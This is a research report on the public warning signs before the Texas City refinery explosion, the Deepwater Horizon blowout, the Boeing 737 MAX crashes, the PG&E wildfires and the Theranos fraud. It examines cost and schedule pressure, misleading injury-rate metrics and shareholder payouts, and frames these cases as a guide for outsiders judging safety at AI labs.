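# Public Warning Signs Before Safety Failures at Boeing, BP, Pacific Gas and Electric and Theranos, and Their Counterparts at AI Labs

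## The five disasters and what counts as a public warning sign

A public warning sign is a fact that outsiders could have learned before a failure and that would have given them reason to think the failure more likely. Investors, regulators, reporters and people who live next to refineries look for such facts, but mostly don't know which ones deserve attention. One way to find out is to take disasters whose records investigators have since opened and check what outsiders could have read beforehand.

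This report covers five disasters at four companies. Two happened at BP: the explosion at its Texas City refinery in 2005 and the blowout that destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010. The others are the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, the wildfires that power lines of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) started in Northern California in 2017 and 2018, and the collapse of the blood-testing company Theranos. These cases are useful now because outsiders want to know how safely work is done at the AI labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. As with the four earlier companies, outsiders have to judge from whatever filings, news reports, employee statements and official records they can get.

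### What happened

The Texas City refinery was the third largest in the United States. BP had acquired it in its 1999 merger with the American oil company Amoco. On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit that makes ingredients for gasoline overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The excess shot out of an old vent stack, and the vapor caught fire. The explosions killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. All 15 were contractors working in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the drum that overflowed. Officials ordered 43,000 people to stay indoors, and losses exceeded $1.5 billion.

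Five years later, BP was drilling the Macondo well, about 50 miles off Louisiana, from the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the drilling contractor Transocean. On April 20, 2010, while the crew was plugging the well for later use, oil and gas surged up to the rig and exploded. Eleven men died, the rig sank, and about four million barrels of oil escaped into the Gulf of Mexico. The usual figure of 17 injured, also given in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), covers only people who went straight to the hospital. Transocean still faced 63 injury claims in 2014.

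The 737 MAX was the fourth generation of an airliner first certified in 1967. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, approved it on March 8, 2017, and airlines began carrying passengers on it that May. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, killing 157. On both flights, software called MCAS, acting on a faulty sensor reading, pushed the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it. The crashes killed 346 people in total. An Indonesian diver also died during the search for the Lion Air victims, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

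The California fires of October 2017 killed 44 people, but half of them died in the Tubbs Fire, which state investigators blamed on a private electrical system beside a house, according to PBS's *Deadly 2017 California fire caused by privately owned electrical system, report concludes* (2019). PG&E's equipment ignited 17 of the 21 major fires in the wine country, and those 17 killed 22 people, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Modifying Conditions of Probation* (2020). In November 2018, a worn hook on a PG&E transmission tower broke and dropped a live line, starting the Camp Fire. It destroyed the town of Paradise and killed 85 people, more than any other wildfire in the state's history. PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. The district attorney told reporters he could not prove that the company had caused the remaining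 death, according to KPBS's *Profits Over Safety* (2020).

Theranos is the case least like the others. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, promised a device that could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger prick. By 2013 the company claimed to offer hundreds of tests and had begun testing customers in Walgreens pharmacies. The device gave inaccurate results. Theranos was in fact diluting samples and running tests on another manufacturer's commercial machines, according to Relihan's *4 red flags that signaled Theranos' downfall*, an account of a talk by John Carreyrou, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who broke the story in 2015. By then private investors had valued the company at $9 billion. In March 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets, announced fraud charges in *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged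 With Massive Fraud* (2018). Theranos and Holmes settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Criminal charges followed in June, when prosecutors alleged two schemes, one against investors and one against doctors and patients (Digital Health, 2018). That September Theranos (2018) told its stockholders that it would dissolve and that they would get nothing.

These companies owed outsiders very different amounts of information. BP and Boeing were publicly traded multinationals that had to publish accounts, though accounts for a whole group reveal little about one refinery unit or one sensor. PG&E also had shareholders, but it was a monopoly and state regulators set its prices, so much of its maintenance spending went through public proceedings. Theranos was private and had to publish almost nothing about its finances.

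Theranos also differs from the other three companies because it committed fraud as well as testing unsafely, whereas nobody at the others wanted an explosion, a fire or a crash. Fraud changes what an outsider should look for, because managers are then producing reassuring information for outsiders to find. "Before" means before the explosion, fire or crash at the other companies, but fraud leaves no obvious moment of failure, so for Theranos it has to mean before Carreyrou's first article in 2015.

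### Four grades of visibility

Official investigators use the phrase "warning signs" to include evidence that no investor or neighbor could have seen. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board wrote of signs at Texas City going back several years, but many of those it described were in BP's own audits and surveys. Graham and Reilly (2011), in *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly*, told Congress on behalf of the presidential commission on the oil spill that workers on the Deepwater Horizon had misread clear warning signs, meaning the results of a pressure test on the day of the blowout. Each piece of evidence therefore needs to be classed as published, obtainable, internal or after the fact.

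Published facts are warning signs that were in print before the disaster. In August 2016, a federal jury convicted PG&E of five felony counts of knowingly violating pipeline safety standards and one of obstructing investigators. The case followed the 2010 explosion of a gas pipeline in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco, which killed eight people. Anyone in California who followed the news could have known about the convictions fourteen months before the fires of October 2017.

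A fact was obtainable if anyone could have requested it or read it in filings, even if no newspaper had reported it. In 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, cited as unsafe a blowdown drum, a vessel that catches what a plant's relief valves release in an emergency. The drum was similar to the one that overflowed at Texas City thirteen years later. Amoco argued that the design met industry standards, and OSHA withdrew the citation as part of a settlement. Members of the public can request enforcement records of this kind, but someone who obtained this one in 2004 would have found a closed case about a different drum, so an obtainable fact could still be a weak warning.

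Internal facts were known only to the firm or its regulator. For example, a BP safety plan for 2005 listed as a "key risk" that "Texas City kills someone in the next 12-18 months." The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) quoted the line in a statement presenting its findings two years after the explosion.

The last grade, after the fact, is for things that only a later inquiry brought out. Inquiries also bring out internal facts, but somebody at the firm or its regulator knew those before the disaster. Days before the Camp Fire, contractors climbed the towers of the line that started it and reported no worn hooks. Inspectors who went back after the fire found 32 gouged so deeply that they needed immediate replacement, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judging by the inspection records, nobody at PG&E knew about those hooks before the fire.

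### Three questions to ask of any sign

Each grade applies to a fact as of a particular date, so we first ask when an outsider could have known it. Facts can become public years after the event. In 2007 a PG&E engineer wrote that a failure on the line that later started the Camp Fire was "imminent," but the public learned of this only from a grand jury report in June 2020. The date also determines which disaster a sign could have warned of. In June 2018 state investigators announced that PG&E's lines had started a dozen of the October 2017 fires. This came too late to warn of those fires, but it was a public warning five months before the Camp Fire. Likewise, the Lion Air crash counts as a public warning for the later Ethiopian Airlines crash.

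Warning signs also differ in how specific they are to the thing that failed. The San Bruno conviction concerned buried gas pipes, while the fires came from overhead electric lines that a different part of the company maintained. The conviction was still useful evidence about the company's habits, since the jury had found that it knowingly broke maintenance rules, but nobody in Paradise could have used it to work out which tower to worry about. Several firms can also share the blame for a failure. Graham and Reilly attributed the Macondo blowout to mistakes by BP, Transocean and Halliburton, the contractor that cemented the well, so someone who studied only BP would have been looking at one of the three companies responsible.

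People most often fail to ask how common the sign was at firms that did not fail. BP's own "key risk", a prediction that someone would die at the refinery within 12 to 18 months, is a good test. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 23 people had died there in the 30 years before the explosion, or about one every 16 months. BP was therefore predicting that deaths would continue at about the same rate as before.

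The findings about BP's safety culture have much the same problem. After the Texas City disaster, BP set up an outside panel under former Secretary of State James Baker to examine its refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found significant weaknesses at all five of BP's US refineries, and its members were under no illusion that such weaknesses were limited to BP. Yet only the Texas City refinery had suffered a disaster on that scale. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often a sign appears at firms that later fail than at firms that do not. A sign that is equally common in both groups has a ratio of one and does not help an outsider predict failure, however alarming it looks in an accident report. Accident investigators rarely supply this comparison, because they are sent to sites where accidents have happened.

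### Process safety, cost pressure and schedule pressure

The injury rate fails the test of specificity because it mainly reflects personal safety, which is different from process safety. Personal safety concerns common injuries, such as those from falls, cuts and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety is the prevention of rare, large accidents such as explosions. It depends on things like corrosion, pressure relief, alarms and equipment design, so a handrail that prevents falls does nothing to keep a tower from overfilling.

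An outsider who used the standard injury rate to identify dangerous sites would have done worse than one who ignored it. The rate counts recordable cases per 100 full-time workers a year. OSHA's version leaves out deaths, and BP's counted a death the same as any other recordable injury. Texas City had a very low rate before the explosion, and the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury figures at its US refineries for evidence that its process safety was acceptable. OSHA was concentrating its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates. In 2012 federal investigators reported that BP and Transocean had been similarly preoccupied with worker injuries before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, and one of them, Cheryl MacKenzie, spoke of an "eerie resemblance" between the two accidents, according to Insurance Journal (2012). Graham and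 Reilly pointed out that the US offshore industry reported more deaths per hour worked than its British, Norwegian, Canadian and Australian counterparts but fewer injuries, which suggests that many injuries went unreported.

The distinction comes from the chemical industry but applies equally to aircraft and power lines. PG&E could have prevented every injury to its line workers and still had a hook wearing through in the Feather River Canyon.

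Cost pressure and deferred maintenance both push a firm toward large accidents. Cost pressure is pressure to spend less than the firm's own staff or auditors say it needs to operate safely. In 2007, the PG&E engineer asked for $800,000 to replace a section of the line. The company set aside $200,000, then scrapped the job in 2009, according to KPBS. This is also a case of deferred maintenance, meaning repair or replacement that a firm has identified as needed and put off. A spending cut counts as cost pressure only if someone inside the firm has said the money was necessary, so cost pressure is hard to detect from outside. The firm may publish a budget cut, but the objection to it usually stays internal.

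Schedule pressure is pressure to finish or ship by a date even if that means shortening or skipping checks. Before the startup at Texas City, supervisors who knew that a level gauge was faulty signed off on equipment checks that no one had done. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board attributed this to pressure to keep production going. It helps to distinguish schedule pressure from cost pressure because the evidence tends to be in different places. Evidence of cost pressure, if there is any, is in budgets and accounts, while evidence of schedule pressure is in launch dates and delivery promises. On a drilling rig the two are hard to separate, since every extra day costs money. Graham and Reilly found that many of the decisions that raised the risk at Macondo had saved the companies significant time and money, "whether purposeful or not."

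## What official inquiries found about cost and schedule pressure at BP and Boeing

Investigators can rarely trace a broken piece of equipment to a budget cut. They came closest at Texas City, where BP's frequent audits of the refinery had documented a decade of spending decisions. The evidence from the Macondo well is weaker because it consists mostly of choices that saved time, and nobody has established why people made them. Boeing had an obvious commercial motive, but it better explains why pilots knew so little about MCAS than why one faulty sensor could activate it.

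### How spending cuts reached the tower at Texas City

Amoco had been cutting the refinery's budget for years before BP took over. In 2002 a BP vice president asked how the site had got into such a poor state. Staff found that capital spending had fallen 84 percent between 1992 and 2000, and maintenance spending 41 percent over roughly the same period, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). They concluded that the refinery's reliability problems were "clearly linked" to the maintenance cuts.

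BP's chief executive ordered another cut in 1999, telling the newly merged company to reduce its business units' cash costs to at least 25 percent below their 1998 level by 2001. The head of refining told managers that this was more of a directive than a loose target. Texas City's fixed costs fell 23 percent within a year. Managers there cut inspection and maintenance staff, training courses and fire drills, and spent 45 percent less on the capital projects that kept the plant safe and legal.

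BP pressed its Texas City refinery to cut costs although people inside the company said it needed the money. In 2002 a BP study team, whose findings went to executives in London, counted more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years and warned of a major accident. The team recommended spending another $235 million on maintenance. Two months later the vice president for refining told managers that the business was in financial "crisis mode" and that they should curb spending. In 2003 BP's safety auditors complained of a "checkbook mentality" at Texas City, meaning that managers spent whatever money they had instead of working out what the risks required and asking for it. In late 2004, after three major accidents in one year, BP's refining leaders challenged the refinery to cut another 25 percent from its 2005 budget. The refinery's manager argued that the cut was too deep and got less than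 half of it restored.

High maintenance spending can reflect either good upkeep or repairs after equipment breaks, so the totals for Texas City could mislead. Maintenance spending there rose 33 percent in 2003 and 2004, but the Board found that much of the increase went on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. Solomon Associates, a firm that compares refineries for their owners, found that Texas City spent more on maintenance than refineries of similar size and complexity, and BP's managers responded by setting a goal to close the gap. Solomon also ranked Texas City 79th out of 82 American refineries for how much of the time its equipment was fit to run.

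The cuts affected the blowdown drum, staffing and instruments of the unit that exploded. The drum vented directly into the air through a stack. A flare would have burned off the vapor, and Amoco's own standards called for replacing such stacks whenever a unit had a major modification. In 1993 Amoco turned down a $400 million project that would have removed all of the refinery's stacks, and in 1997 it replaced this drum with a similar one. BP had a chance to connect the drum to a flare in 2002, when engineers designing a flare line for a neighboring unit asked whether to make the pipe big enough for both units. A smaller pipe would save $150,000, and the refinery manager told them to "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases." The Board concluded that a flare would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe.

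After the 1999 cuts, one operator instead of two watched the controls for that part of the refinery, and managers later gave the same operator a third unit to run. A 2003 hazard review recommended a second person for startups, but BP never acted on it. The central training department had shrunk from 28 people to eight. On the day of the explosion, a gauge showed the liquid in the tower at under nine feet and falling, when it was actually rising to 158 feet, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. Supervisors had known the gauge was faulty, but the maintenance schedule had no time left to repair it.

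In its own final report, in December 2005, BP stressed that its staff had failed to follow established procedures when they overfilled the tower, as EHS Today reported in *BP* (2005). Operators had indeed pumped liquid in for three hours with the outlet valve shut. But in the previous five years the liquid had risen past the top of the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of startups, and BP had not investigated any of those startups. The operators were also working from outdated instructions and had done 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. BP did not explain why it ran the unit this way, and money was a large part of the reason.

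Besides cost pressure, BP's refinery had high management turnover, with nine managers since 1997, which would have hurt safety on any budget. Turnover and cost pressure also made each other worse. Merritt (2007), in *Testimony of Carolyn W. Merritt*, told Congress as chair of the Chemical Safety Board that managers could collect the reward for meeting cost targets and leave before the consequences arrived.

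### Why a falling injury rate reassured BP's managers

BP's bonus plan at Texas City gave cost a weight of 50 percent and safety 10 percent. In 2003 and 2004 the plan's only safety measure was the recordable injury rate, which gave managers a reason to try to prevent the kind of accident that the rate counted. They retrained nearly the whole workforce in safe behavior and logged 48,000 observations of people at work in 2004. When BP's head of refining visited that July, they could show him the refinery's best injury rate ever.

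The figures for process safety were getting worse at the same time. Leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The share of safety fixes called for by the refinery's own reviews that it closed on target fell from 95 percent to 79 percent over the same period. The manager responsible said this fall began when BP dropped the measure from the bonus formula. BP was collecting both sets of figures, but nobody's pay depended on them. The share of fixes closed on target was a leading indicator, a measure that changes before the outcome it is meant to predict.

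In late 2004 the manager of BP's refinery also hired a consultancy, the Telos Group, to find out the "brutal facts" about safety there. The consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. They reported in January 2005 that workers had "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents," and that they had never seen such intense worry among the people closest to the equipment. Workers thought their managers paid too much attention to seat belts and too little to explosions. Many also believed that the company rewarded production and staying within budget before anything else.

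The manager accepted all of this. On March 17 he summarized the survey for the refinery's supervisors, and in the same message told them that safety performance so far in 2005 "may be the best ever." The explosion came six days later. A BP safety executive told the Board's investigators that senior leaders had considered stepping in at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved. This is strong evidence that relying on the wrong measure can do harm, because leaders gave injury rates more weight than a survey, several audits and three deaths in the previous year.

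Outsiders could see almost none of this, but they could have read about BP's refinery at Grangemouth, Scotland, which had a large fire and two other serious incidents in 2000. The British safety regulator published a long report on them in 2003. In 2004, three BP engineers, one of whom managed process safety at Texas City, published an article on the lessons. They wrote that safety at Grangemouth "was unofficially sacrificed to cost reductions" and that injury figures were a poor guide to process safety. Readers of the trade literature could therefore have learned from BP's own staff that the company had let cost-cutting damage safety at one refinery, but they would have had to guess whether the same was true of the others.

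### Time saved at the Macondo well

The well was behind schedule and cost BP about $1.5 million a day, according to Howell (2010), who covered the inquiry for the news service Greenwire. A hurricane had damaged the first rig, and the Deepwater Horizon did not take over until the end of January 2010. In early April, the weight of the drilling fluid cracked the rock near the bottom of the well. BP stopped drilling about 1,800 feet short of its target. The crew then had to seal the well so that a smaller, cheaper rig could later produce the oil.

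To seal the well, workers lowered steel pipe, called casing, into the hole and pumped cement down the inside and up around the outside. Fittings called centralizers hold the casing in the middle of the hole. If the casing leans to one side, the cement flows up the wider gap and leaves mud in the narrower one, and gas can flow up through the mud. BP's original design called for at least 16 centralizers, but the supplier had only six of the preferred kind in stock. An engineer at Halliburton, the cementing contractor, ran a computer model that showed six were too few, so BP flew out 15 more.

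*The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, a chapter of the January 2011 final report by the presidential National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, describes a decision about centralizers. These fittings keep the casing centered in the hole, and the crew used six instead of adding 15 more. John Guide, who led BP's well team, objected to the extra ones because they appeared to be the wrong type and he worried that pieces would come off in the hole. He also pointed out that they would take ten hours to install, which would cost about $600,000 at Howell's figure. The Commission thought that fear of the fittings catching on other equipment had driven the decision, and it could not establish that 15 more would have prevented the blowout.

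The cement is a better example of haste. Halliburton had filled it with nitrogen bubbles to make it lighter, and cement of this kind becomes porous if the bubbles merge before it hardens. Three laboratory tests had indicated that the mixture would be unstable. Halliburton began a fourth, with a longer preparation time, at about two in the morning on April 18. That test normally takes 48 hours, and the crew finished pumping the cement slightly sooner than that, early on April 20. Halliburton may therefore have pumped it when every result it had was bad. Later that morning BP sent home a team of specialists who had been waiting on the rig to check the cement. BP's engineers relied on the absence of fluid leaking into the rock during pumping, which was little evidence of where the cement had gone or whether it was sound.

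One time-saving choice could also lead to another risk. BP had decided that the Deepwater Horizon should install a device that locks the casing in place, because this rig could do it faster than the next one. The engineers wanted to do this last, with a long pipe hanging below the device as a weight, so they planned to put the upper cement plug 3,300 feet below the seabed. This meant replacing 3,300 feet of heavy mud with much lighter seawater, which put more strain on the doubtful cement at the bottom.

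The Commission listed nine decisions that had raised the risk and found a safer alternative to each. Seven of the nine had saved time. But some of the compromises over the cement were not made to save time. BP used less cement than its own guidelines implied, and pumped it slowly, because its engineers were afraid of cracking the rock again. They focused so much on this danger that they gave too little thought to other dangers.

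People argued for months about whether anyone had knowingly put money ahead of safety. In November 2010 the Commission's chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, said he had not seen anyone make a "conscious decision to favor dollars over safety," as Claims Journal (2010) reported. Representative Edward Markey stood by earlier accusations from Congress that BP had a long history of cutting costs to increase profit, according to the Associated Press (2010). Bartlit then complained that the media had drawn "overarching conclusions" from his presentation, according to Facing South's *Spill panel* (2010). By December the Commission's own staff were saying that "production trumped safety," a phrase that the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, quoted in *BP Oil Spill Commission Staff* (2010). In its final report the Commission said that it could not tell whether anyone had knowingly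 chosen a riskier option because it was cheaper, and that nobody would ever know what had motivated the men on the rig who died.

These statements are easier to reconcile than the argument suggested. The Commission accepted choosing a faster method if someone had shown it to be equally safe, but it criticized BP's team for having no formal system for showing this. When every hour is expensive and nobody has to justify the quicker option, cost can shape a series of decisions without anyone deciding to put money first. An outsider would therefore probably never have seen a leaked memo that ranked money above safety.

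### The race with Airbus and the training that pilots did not get

In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling airliner with new engines that burned less fuel. Airlines ordered it in large numbers. Boeing responded in 2011 with the 737 MAX, a 737 with new engines, instead of designing a new aircraft. One attraction for airlines was that their 737 pilots could move to the MAX after a short course on a computer, which the FAA calls Level B training. This avoided flight simulator sessions, which are expensive and take pilots off the schedule. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had made Level B training a design objective for the MAX.

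Boeing also had a direct financial stake in avoiding simulator training for MAX pilots. Its contract with Southwest Airlines, which flew only 737s, required Boeing to pay the airline $1 million for every MAX delivered if pilots needed that training. Boeing's staff resisted any suggestion that it might be necessary. In 2017 they talked Lion Air, which later had the first MAX crash, out of giving its pilots simulator sessions.

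The aim affected how Boeing handled MCAS. The 737 MAX's new engines were larger and sat further forward, so the nose tended to rise too far in some extreme maneuvers, and Boeing added MCAS to push it back down. The plane has two sensors that measure the angle at which air meets the wing, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single bad sensor could trigger it repeatedly. Boeing's engineers accepted this because they assumed pilots would recognize and correct the problem within about four seconds. One of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic.

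The pilots were therefore the backup for a single sensor, and Boeing's sales promise left them less prepared for that role. Regulators might have asked for more training if Boeing had presented MCAS as an important new system. Instead, the company played it down and had references to it removed from the pilots' manual, and most pilots first heard of it after the Lion Air crash. The mistaken assumption about reaction times explains the decision to use one sensor at least as much as money does.

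The evidence on schedule pressure varies in quality. House investigators emphasized a countdown clock that managers used to remind staff of the days left until the program's next milestones. Plenty of well-run projects have one, so the clock is weak evidence unless someone skipped a check because of it. Stronger evidence comes from the first MAX simulators, whose faults the investigators connected to a rushed schedule, and from Boeing's rejection of synthetic airspeed, a system that uses other data to check readings from the aircraft's sensors. An engineer who had argued for the system complained that managers had turned it down because of its cost and its possible effect on training. The investigators also obtained a 2016 survey, the closest Boeing equivalent to the Telos survey, about undue pressure on Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf.

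Democratic staff wrote the House report for the committee's majority, so it is not a bipartisan finding. They had extensive evidence, including about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen formal interviews, but they also relied on whistleblowers, who by nature have complaints. The contract terms and internal emails do not depend on who collected them. The staff's judgments, such as their description of the FAA's oversight as "grossly insufficient," call for more caution. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the MAX's certification had complied with the rules. The staff did not really dispute this, but took it as proof that the rules were inadequate.

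### What outsiders could have known

Sorted by visibility, the findings on all three accidents look like this:

| Finding | Visibility before the disaster |
|---|---|
| Cost-cutting had harmed safety at BP's Grangemouth refinery | Published in 2003 and 2004 |
| BP's 25 percent cuts at Texas City, the "checkbook mentality" audit and the Telos survey | Internal |
| The Texas City drum had no flare | Partly obtainable, from OSHA's closed case on a similar drum; BP's reasons were internal |
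| Tests suggested that the Macondo cement was unstable | Internal, mostly to Halliburton |
| BP planned an unusually deep cement plug | Internal to BP and the federal regulator, which approved it four days before the blowout |
| Most of the risky decisions at Macondo had saved time | After the fact |
| Boeing was racing the A320neo and promising airlines no simulator training | Published |
| The Southwest price penalty and the countdown clock | Internal |
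| MCAS relied on one sensor | Internal before the Lion Air crash; published in November 2018, four months before the second crash |

The public findings were mostly general, such as that Boeing had a strong competitor or that BP had once cut costs too far in Scotland. Only the companies and their regulators knew the facts that pointed to a particular tower, well or sensor. The last row is an exception. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA warned airlines that one wrong sensor reading could repeatedly push the plane's nose down.

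### What an inquiry into a failure can show

All three inquiries started from a disaster, so they can show how pressure affected a piece of equipment but not how often similar pressure does no harm. In one of the most damning lines in the Commission's report, a BP engineer wrote of the Macondo cement job that they would "probably be fine." Engineers must have written much the same about many wells that were fine, but no commission has reviewed those emails.

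What investigators find also depends partly on what they expect to find. The Chemical Safety Board modeled its work on the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which had closely examined the effects of budgets and schedules. The Board was right to look beyond the operators, but an investigator with 30,000 documents from almost any large company will find some in which people complain about money.

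In early 2004, BP's own auditors reviewed the safety audits of 35 business units, including the one that contained Texas City. The most common problem, found in 28 of the units, was poor leadership and accountability on safety. If the Texas City unit was one of the 28, and the only one of the 35 to go on to a disaster, then the problem was present at the one failure and at 27 of the other 34 units, for a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. On those assumptions, the finding would have been almost no help in predicting which unit would have an explosion.

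The 1999 spending target is more informative, because BP's refineries responded to it differently. One refinery manager thought a 25 percent cut was unsafe after years of earlier cuts and refused to carry it out in full. Texas City came close to the target and later had an explosion. We would expect this pattern if the cuts mattered, but the comparison covers only a handful of plants, and Texas City differed from the others in more than its budget. Its managers considered it the most complex refinery in the world. The comparison still suggests that outsiders who hear of a company-wide cut should ask how each site carried it out, though that information is usually internal.

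Competition is an even less useful sign by itself. Airbus competed with Boeing for the same customers, who pressed for low training costs, and the A320neo has had no comparable crashes. Luck and alertness also affect whether a disaster happens. Four months before the Macondo blowout, another Transocean rig had a near miss in the North Sea. As at Macondo, the crew had tested a barrier in the well and declared it sound, and it failed while they were replacing mud with seawater, but they closed the well in time. The incident caused 11 days of extra work and cost about £5 million. The lessons never reached the crew of the Deepwater Horizon.

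The contractors at Texas City also worked at other plants, so they were probably the people best placed to make comparisons. Senior contractors told the Telos consultants about many specific hazards there that they would not expect to find elsewhere in the area. Such complaints are more useful than general ones about budgets because they describe how the site differed from its neighbors. The public could not read the contractors' complaints until the Chemical Safety Board released the Telos documents in March 2007, two years after the explosion.

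## Buybacks, dividends and earnings targets as signs of deferred safety spending

Unlike the contractors' complaints, BP's payouts to shareholders were public, because listed companies publish these figures every quarter. A company can pay a dividend, which is a sum for each share, or make a buyback, which means purchasing its own shares on the market. After a disaster, critics often describe these payouts as money that should have gone into safety. The figures are reliable, but they are weak evidence about safety unless someone can link them to specific work that the company put off.

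### Boeing's payouts

From 2013 through 2018, Boeing spent $40.8 billion buying back its own shares and paid $16.2 billion in dividends. The yearly figures come from Boeing's annual reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission and, for 2018, from its *Form 8-K* (2019), which announced that year's results.

| $ billions | Buybacks | Dividends | Free cash flow | Research and development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
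| 2013 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| 2014 | 6.0 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| 2015 | 6.8 | 2.5 | 6.9 | 3.3 |
| 2016 | 7.0 | 2.8 | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| 2017 | 9.2 | 3.4 | 11.6 | 3.2 |
| 2018 | 9.0 | 3.9 | 13.6 | 3.3 |
| Total | 40.8 | 16.2 | 52.7 | 20.5 |

Boeing's payouts tripled over this period, while its research spending hardly changed except for a jump in 2016. Boeing paid out more than its free cash flow every year from 2014 to 2017, partly by drawing down its cash and investments. Shareholders' equity (what a company owns minus what it owes) fell from $14.9 billion at the end of 2013 to $339 million five years later, largely because of the buybacks. In 2017 Boeing cut spending on buildings and equipment by a third and raised buybacks by about a third.

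Boeing kept this policy after the first crash. In December 2018, less than two months after the crash of Lion Air flight 610, Boeing (2018) announced that it was raising its dividend by 20 percent and that its board had approved buying another $20 billion of shares. It bought $2.3 billion of them in early 2019, all before the middle of March, and paid $1.2 billion in dividends that quarter, according to Boeing (2019). Together, these payments exceeded the quarter's free cash flow of $2.3 billion. The buybacks stopped at about the time of the second crash, an Ethiopian Airlines flight on March 10.

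In January 2019, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that the company had invested nearly $35 billion in key areas over five years while also increasing payouts to shareholders. His investment figure is roughly right. Boeing spent about $28 billion on research, buildings and equipment in those years, and another $4 billion on acquisitions. Over the same period it paid shareholders $52.7 billion, about one and a half times the amount Muilenburg said it had invested.

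None of this shows that Boeing left MCAS relying on one sensor because it was short of money. Free cash flow is what remains after a company has paid for its research, so a large payout does not mean that it spent less on research. The research figure also includes costs such as flight testing and bidding for government contracts, and does not list safety spending separately. Research on the MAX would have been winding down by 2017 in any case, because the FAA approved the aircraft that March.

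Boeing's payouts to shareholders show that it could have afforded the training it was keen to avoid. It had promised Southwest $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator sessions. If it had owed the same to every airline, the bill for the 256 MAX aircraft it delivered in 2018 would have been $256 million, or less than 3 percent of that year's buybacks.

### BP's payouts before Texas City and Macondo

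BP announced its results for 2004 on February 8, 2005, six weeks before the Texas City explosion. It had spent $7.5 billion on buybacks, according to BP's *Final Results* (2005), and the per-share figures in BP's *Annual data 2000-2004* imply that it paid about $6 billion in dividends. Together these came to just under half of the $28.6 billion in cash from its operations. BP also set its quarterly dividend 26 percent higher than a year earlier.

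BP's chief executive, John Browne, promised to return all of the company's free cash flow to shareholders as long as oil stayed above $20 a barrel, according to Euromoney's *BP pledges to return all free cash flow to shareholders*. The total could reach $23 billion over 2005 and 2006, according to the Mail & Guardian's *BP profits surge to $16,21-billion* (2005).

On the same day, BP (2005) said that it would keep capital spending on refining flat at about $1.3 billion. The division that included refining had just made a record profit of $5.6 billion, 78 percent more than the year before. An outsider could have learned all this from that day's announcements, along with BP's plan to give shareholders all its spare cash. This is the closest that the payout evidence in these cases comes to a public warning about the business that failed.

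But BP gave the same reader reasons to feel reassured. Browne said that most of its refining capacity was in the United States and that its refineries were in the top quarter for cash margins and return on investment. BP also reported that its refineries had been available 95.4 percent of the time in 2004. Both figures were averages for a group of refineries, so a reader could not see from them that Solomon Associates had ranked Texas City near the bottom in the country for equipment availability. A refinery can also have a high return on investment because its owner has invested very little in it. The announcements did not disclose that Texas City's manager had just been arguing with his superiors over another 25 percent budget cut.

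Investors could have learned even less from BP's dividends before the Macondo blowout. Dividends rose from 34.85 cents a share in 2005 to 42.30 cents in 2007, according to BP's 2007 annual report. But they had risen every year since 2000, so an investor could not have used them to identify a dangerous year or well.

### PG&E's dividends and Judge Alsup

PG&E's dividends drew the most direct criticism, from a federal judge. The company paid shareholders $925 million in 2016 and $798 million in 2017, according to Claims Journal. In April 2019 Judge William Alsup, who was supervising its probation for the San Bruno crimes, told a hearing that PG&E had "pumped out $4.5 billion in dividends and let the tree budget wither," as KQED reported in *Judge*. That total must cover several years, since it is almost five times the 2016 payout. Alsup barred PG&E from paying dividends until it complied with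 the laws on clearing trees around its lines. In his April 2020 order, he wrote that PG&E had "cheated on maintenance" for years to enlarge dividends, bonuses and political contributions.

Alsup had good evidence that PG&E had not done the work. State investigators had blamed at least three of the 2017 fires on violations of the tree-clearance law. In 2019 PG&E shut off power eight times because of windstorms, and its crews then found a total of 365 trees and limbs lying across the shut-off lines. PG&E itself thought 291 of them would probably have caused sparks, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

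However, evidence about trees does not establish why PG&E left them standing, and later events suggest that money was only part of the problem. By early 2020 PG&E had about 5,000 contractors cutting trees and more than 1,000 inspecting them. The court's monitor checked lines that these inspectors had just covered and found 3,280 risky trees that they had missed. In ten cases PG&E's records wrongly showed that contractors had dealt with a tree. By then PG&E was paying no dividends and spending heavily on trees, but it still could not rely on the work.

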